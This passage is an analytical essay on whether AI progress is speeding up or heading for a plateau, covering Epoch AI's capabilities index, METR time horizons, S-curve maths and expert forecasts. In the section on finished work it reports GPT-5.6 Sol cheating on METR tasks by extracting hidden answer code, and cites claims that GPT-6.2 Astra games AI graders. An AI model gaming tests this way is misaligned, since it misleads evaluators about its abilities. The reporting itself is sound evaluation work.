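The median step was about 2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in most of the scores. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, runs from 159 to 165. Small steps can reverse when Epoch AI recalculates the index. Claude Fable 5 was slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro in an earlier edition but is slightly ahead of it in the September one.

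The size of a typical step partly reflects how often companies release models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, but the median lead since then has been about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is 1.9 points, nearly the same as the median step. If the same companies released models only once a year, the same technology would appear to advance in larger steps.

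The two steps of late 2024 are the only ones too large for the uncertainty to explain. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points in September, and o1 added another 6.0 in December. Together, these steps account for more than a third of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Both came from the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

If the trend in earlier models had continued, the record would have been about 134 when o1 reached 142.7. That trend rose about 6 points a year, so o1 arrived roughly 16 months early. Even a step of this size is small next to the jumps that AI Impacts counted, each worth at least ten years of progress.

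Most new AI models are only slightly better than the last, but these small steps have not all come from refining one method. A new technique produced the two largest gains, and progress has been faster since, much as superconductors improved faster after the 1987 discovery.

### Did progress speed up?

A chart with one jump in it can mislead the eye, so Epoch AI tested for a change of pace more carefully. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, used four measures:

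- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI tried fitting eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a straight line that could bend once, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and five curves that grew steadily steeper. The steepest reached infinity on a definite date.

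A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, as Nagy and colleagues found with other technologies. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to only the early data and measured its prediction error over the next six months. It then added one more model to the data and repeated the test. To check whether the best curve's result was due to luck, it tested whether leaving out some of the data changed which curve predicted best.

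Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models made the best predictions overall. On those lines, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the steepening curves predicted individual measures nearly as well. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about whether it has settled at a new pace or is still speeding up.

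WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its results best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Epoch AI suggests developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend could have gone undetected. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns other skills may not have sped up as much.

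An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted the index with two lines that had to meet, and found that it rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, a speed-up of between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold. That date is suspiciously early, since OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning models until September. Such a fit can't show a sudden jump, so it probably spread the jump over the months before it.

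METR has since found signs of a second speed-up. In November 2026, it published a heavily redacted study of AI research at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. The study included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

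The scores of released models only partly support the claim that progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic's best public model gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. But Sonnet 4.5 was more than three points below OpenAI's GPT-5, so some of the later gain was catching up. The record across all companies rose by about 15 points a year in the earlier period and 18 in the later one. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is also within the range of 162 to 171 that Epoch AI's straight-line trend projects for early September. Public scores alone therefore don't establish a doubling, though they would be slow to reflect one if companies kept their best models internal.

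### Where did the gains come from?

More training compute, better methods and more compute at the time of use can all raise a model's score. In estimates by Ho, Denain and colleagues, training compute and methods have contributed about equally. A fivefold yearly increase in training compute adds about 0.27 units a year on their capability scale, and better methods add about 0.30. The figure for methods is what remains after subtracting the effect of training compute, so it also includes the benefit of letting a model think for longer.

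AI models can improve without more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, took about half as much and scores 23 points higher. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out within a month of each other in 2025, and GPT-5 scored three points higher, although Epoch AI's speculative estimates suggest it used only about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute.

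The effect of reasoning is clearest in two other DeepSeek models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and trained it further to produce R1, which came out less than a month later. By the estimates that Epoch AI uses, the extra training raised the total compute by only about 18 per cent. R1 scored 139.7, up from 133.1 for V3, a gain equal to nearly six months of progress at the recent pace.

R1's gain combines a better method with more computing at the time of use, because the model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The two are hard to separate, since a model has to learn to reason well before extra time helps much. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computing on each question than the standard versions, give some idea of what extra computing adds once a model can reason. They score between 0.3 and 3 points higher, which equals at most about eleven weeks of ordinary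 progress.

The jump of late 2024 therefore came mainly from reasoning, a new way of training and using models. Developers can keep improving reasoning, as they have since, but another jump of that size would probably need another new idea.

### Do better scores mean more finished work?

A computer must be able to grade METR's tasks, and the instructions must make sense to a newcomer. Most jobs, however, involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that nobody has fully defined. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

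Tests can also contain mistakes. When METR revised its task set, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed another 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. Such flaws can lower a model's score as well as raise it, since a faulty test can reject a correct answer. GPT-5's estimated horizon was longer after the revision.

Cheating is a more worrying problem because better models may be better at it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR said the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

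The November update included tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the METR researchers who marked the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

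Judgment doesn't necessarily improve along with scores. By late November, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will like. That is one blogger's view, backed by mostly negative comments from users. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with.

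Ramez Naam, whose argument about hard problems Branwen had answered, thinks benchmark trends badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared those trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He says the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

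This is the most direct evidence on finished work, but it covers only a few months at one company. Staff may also give better models messier jobs, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. Naam calls AI's abilities in real work impressive. His data count against forecasts that are based on treating METR's chart as a measure of whole jobs, an interpretation METR also rejects. They don't suggest that AI has stopped improving.

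## Can anyone tell when the curve will flatten?

People would see steady progress on both an exponential and the early part of an S-curve. To tell the two apart, a forecaster has to measure how far AI has fallen below the exponential. For most of the climb, that gap is smaller than the measurement error.

### How far behind does an S-curve fall?

The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has this formula:

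**level = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))**

Here r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date of the *turning point*, when the level reaches half of the ceiling and the yearly gains start to shrink. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential ceiling × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing one formula by the other gives a simple result:

**shortfall below the exponential = share of the ceiling reached**

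At 10 per cent of the ceiling, the S-curve is 10 per cent below the exponential. At the turning point it is 50 per cent below, a gap of only one doubling. The last column of the table assumes that the exponential doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizons.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall | Delay behind the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2 days |
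| 10% | 10% | 18 days |
| 25% | 25% | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 50% | 4 months |
| 90% | 90% | 13 months |

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, with a range of 2.8 to 12 hours. Suppose the exponential had predicted 5.3 hours, but AI was already at the turning point, halfway to the ceiling, so the measured horizon was only half the prediction. A range with the same proportions would run from 1.4 to 6 hours, which still includes 5.3. One measurement at the turning point therefore couldn't rule out an exponential. Results from several models narrow the uncertainty, but the shortfall might have to reach a factor of four before it was indisputable. By then AI would be at 75 per cent of the ceiling, about six months past the turning point.

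The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. If the horizon is now 5 hours, a ceiling of 100 hours would put the horizon 5 per cent below the exponential, and a ceiling of 1,000 hours would put it 0.5 per cent below. No existing AI test could detect the difference between the two.

The sceptical blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* says logistic growth means that AI will improve more slowly in future, but this is true only after the curve's inflection point. Before that, an S-curve, like an exponential, rises by more each year than it did the year before.

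### Many curves fit the same data

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, fitted four curves to METR's results. One is a straight line, which represents exponential growth because the post plotted each model's ability on a scale that works like the logarithm of the time horizon. Two others bend upwards, and the fourth is an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted the models' successes and failures about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that would take a person a month or 125 years.

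| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Forecasts that growth will explode are as hard to test against the data as forecasts that it will stop. The post also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but METR's data hardly changed the date implied by the author's starting assumptions. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated time horizons for models that answer without writing out any reasoning. An exponential explained 87 per cent of the variation and a curve that reaches infinity explained 82 per cent, but the date at which the second curve reached infinity changed a great deal whenever the researchers resampled their data.

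Epoch AI's test of whether progress had accelerated doesn't settle the matter either, because none of its eight curves had a ceiling.

Forecasters who include a ceiling can easily put it too low. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) simulated mathematical discovery in toy worlds, where its theory predicted that growth would eventually level off. The researchers fitted a curve with a ceiling to the first 100 rounds of one simulation and used it to predict the next 400. The curve levelled off too soon, and a power law with no ceiling predicted better. They concluded that growth had not started to level off in the early rounds, so the fitted ceiling was based only on small bends in the data.

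### A turning point in June 2025?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani claimed that AI had already passed its turning point. The University of Pennsylvania researchers used METR's results for 15 models that were among the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve to its data and found a turning point far in the future, whereas Ge and colleagues dated it to 6 June 2025.

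That date implies a low ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. A logistic curve that passes close to GPT-5 must have been below that horizon in June. Since the curve was then at half its ceiling, the ceiling can't be much above 4.5 hours.

The result depends heavily on how errors are weighted when the curve is fitted. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 per cent error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, where a 10 per cent error is 20 minutes for a model with a 200-minute horizon and 0.4 minutes for one with a 4-minute horizon. After squaring, the first error counts 2,500 times as much. Nearly all the evidence for the turning point therefore comes from a few recent models. The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential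 (27 compared with 340), but METR hadn't chosen its curve to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they had too little data to test any of the curves on new models.

They also proposed a second model, which treats a system's capability as the product of two parts, the basic language model and the ability to reason at length, each following its own S-curve. Such a product can look exponential for a long time. If three parts each improve by 10 per cent a month, together they improve by 33 per cent a month (1.1³). That rate falls to 21 per cent when one part levels off, to 10 per cent when two do, and to zero when all three do. The fitted model put the turning point for basic models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. It forecast that capability would stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then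 level off, unless somebody found another technique as important as reasoning.

### What happened next

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says the new models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on the day the preprint appeared effectively debunked it in real time. METR's first time-horizon estimates for those models came two weeks later. According to the blog *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), they were 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, slightly less than the 6.6 hours for the earlier GPT-5.2.

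These figures come from METR's new tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the ceiling of about 4.5 hours. If the ceiling rises by 55 per cent, as GPT-5's horizon did, it becomes about 7 hours. Both OpenAI models were just below that, and Claude Opus 4.6 was at twice that. Even if METR's correction in March cut Claude's horizon by a full fifth, it would still be 11.6 hours.

Opus 4.6's score was too uncertain to refute the forecast by itself. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the upper end of its range was 98 hours, and METR's David Rein warned that slightly different tasks could have given 8 hours or 20. But in May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which showed that the curve with a turning point in June 2025 was wrong.

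The two-part model did better, since its forecast had growth continuing until the summer of 2026, but growth was faster than forecast. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's original study, GPT-5's horizon of 3.6 hours on the new tasks would have grown to about 11 hours by July 2026, and Mythos Preview had passed that by May. The plateau also doesn't seem to have begun when forecast, if the reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete a task that takes a working week are right.

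A version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, still puts the turning point in the past. It also repeats that the aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. The forum post's four curves support that more modest claim. But the same data fit an exponential equally well, so the curves don't support the paper's new full title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

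### When the scale bends

A bend in METR's chart could also come from its tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates from the results how difficulty rises with human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

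If AI's underlying ability rose steadily, its time horizon would grow very quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then more slowly, which someone watching the chart could mistake for the start of a plateau. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far. But METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty changes for longer tasks. If difficulty rises steeply with length, the curve will flatten even if AI keeps improving as before, while if difficulty hardly rises, it will climb sharply.

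### Forecasts of a plateau that came too early

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the Pennsylvania paper first place in a mock hall of fame for forecasters who predicted S-curves too soon. Second place went to a long series of official solar power forecasts, which repeatedly predicted that growth in new installations would level off, though it continued at about the same rate. Third place went to the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. Each time, the UN predicted that the decline would slow almost at once, but the rates kept falling. Birth rates can't fall forever, and South Korea's may have stopped falling last year, but the UN had expected that much earlier.

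These forecasters were right that the trend had to end, but they had no particular reason to think it would end soon. Astral Codex Ten concludes that an exponential doesn't have to turn into an S-curve at the moment someone happens to analyse it.

The hall of fame contains only forecasts that failed, and those of Newcomb and Rutherford are famous because they failed, so these examples can't show how often forecasters predict a plateau too early. A 1976 prediction that the airspeed record would stop rising would have been right for the next fifty years.

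### As long again

Alexander also proposes a rule for people who don't understand what drives a trend. Under this rule, known as Lindy's law, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. He illustrates it with two geysers. If one last erupted 100,000 years ago, it is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because a visitor would have to arrive at a very unusual moment in its cycle. If the other erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

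The rule assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. Most people date the period in which developers have improved AI by scaling it up from 2019, so by 2026 it had lasted seven years. It will end within two more years only if we are already more than seven ninths of the way through it:

**chance of ending within two years = 1 − 7/9 = 22 per cent**

By the same calculation, the chance that it ends within seven more years is 1 − 7/14, or one half. Alexander calls seven years the average, but it is the median. The mean is infinite, because very long trends don't become rare fast enough. The chance of at least another 70 years is 1 in 11, and the chance of at least another 700 is 1 in 101. Lasting ten times as long is about a tenth as likely, so it adds about as much to the mean, and the same is true of every further tenfold increase.

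The answer depends on when the trend began, and Alexander admits that starting in 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. The table applies his rule to other starting points, counting up to May 2026, when he published the essay.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within two more |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks' success at labelling photographs, 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| GPT-1, 2018 | 8 | 20% |
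| GPT-2, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 | 54% |

The last row may well be the right one. Alexander's rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI found that AI progress changed pace when reasoning models arrived. But the rule doesn't predict whether progress will speed up or slow down at the next change, and in 2024 it sped up.

The other objection is that the rule ignores what people know about AI. It would give the same 22 per cent if chip factories had just burned down. Alexander accepts this, and says the best way to predict a trend is to understand the process behind it. He thinks AI forecasters understand some of it, such as what data centres cost, but not why scaling laws work or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of data. He challenges anyone who expects a plateau to explain either their model of AI progress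 or why they aren't using Lindy's law.

Limits on chips, power and money will probably slow the growth of training compute from fivefold a year to between 1.5-fold and threefold. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that compute growth accounts for slightly less than half of the yearly gain in capability. If methods kept improving as before, capability would grow at about 80 per cent of its recent pace with compute growing 2.5-fold a year, and at about 65 per cent with compute growing 1.5-fold. Methods may also improve more slowly when compute is short, so the real slowdown could be larger. These limits therefore make a slowdown within a few years much more likely than Lindy's law implies, but they don't by themselves mean that AI will stop improving.

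### What do forecasters expect?

The OECD's scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range from a stall to an acceleration by 2030. Forecasters who make narrower predictions disagree mainly about whether AI's contribution to research will make up for slower growth in computing.

Forecasters who focus on computing expect a slowdown. Toby Ord expects progress to slow after 2027, which fits his argument that reinforcement learning's early gains, which took little compute, are over. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a slowdown at about the same time, while Epoch AI has been more optimistic about the same constraints.

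The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to model how AI speeds up AI research. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reported that an improved model put the group's median date for the full automation of coding three to five years later. Changes to the model, mostly to the part about automated research, had affected the group's views more than the new evidence from those eight months. A forecast that can move by several years without much new evidence isn't precise, although the group has published its assumptions for others to check.

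In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee describes making forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and finding a month later that those about software engineering already looked much too conservative. She had good access to the evidence, and the best measured time horizon when she made the forecasts was about five hours.

Growth could also accelerate before it flattens. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a possible sequence that begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each better generation takes less time to produce, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Some steps, such as training a large model, can't be shortened indefinitely, so growth settles into a faster exponential. Finally it approaches a ceiling and flattens. Someone who fitted a single S-curve during the first stage would miss the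 two faster stages before the plateau.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that extending trends can't predict either breakthroughs or plateaus, though forecasters can be more confident when several independent trends agree. A plateau caused by a shortage of computing power should be easier to predict than one caused by a lack of ideas, because chip orders, power contracts and building sites would show the shortage a year or more before it affected test scores. There is no similar warning when researchers are about to run out of ways to improve a technique.
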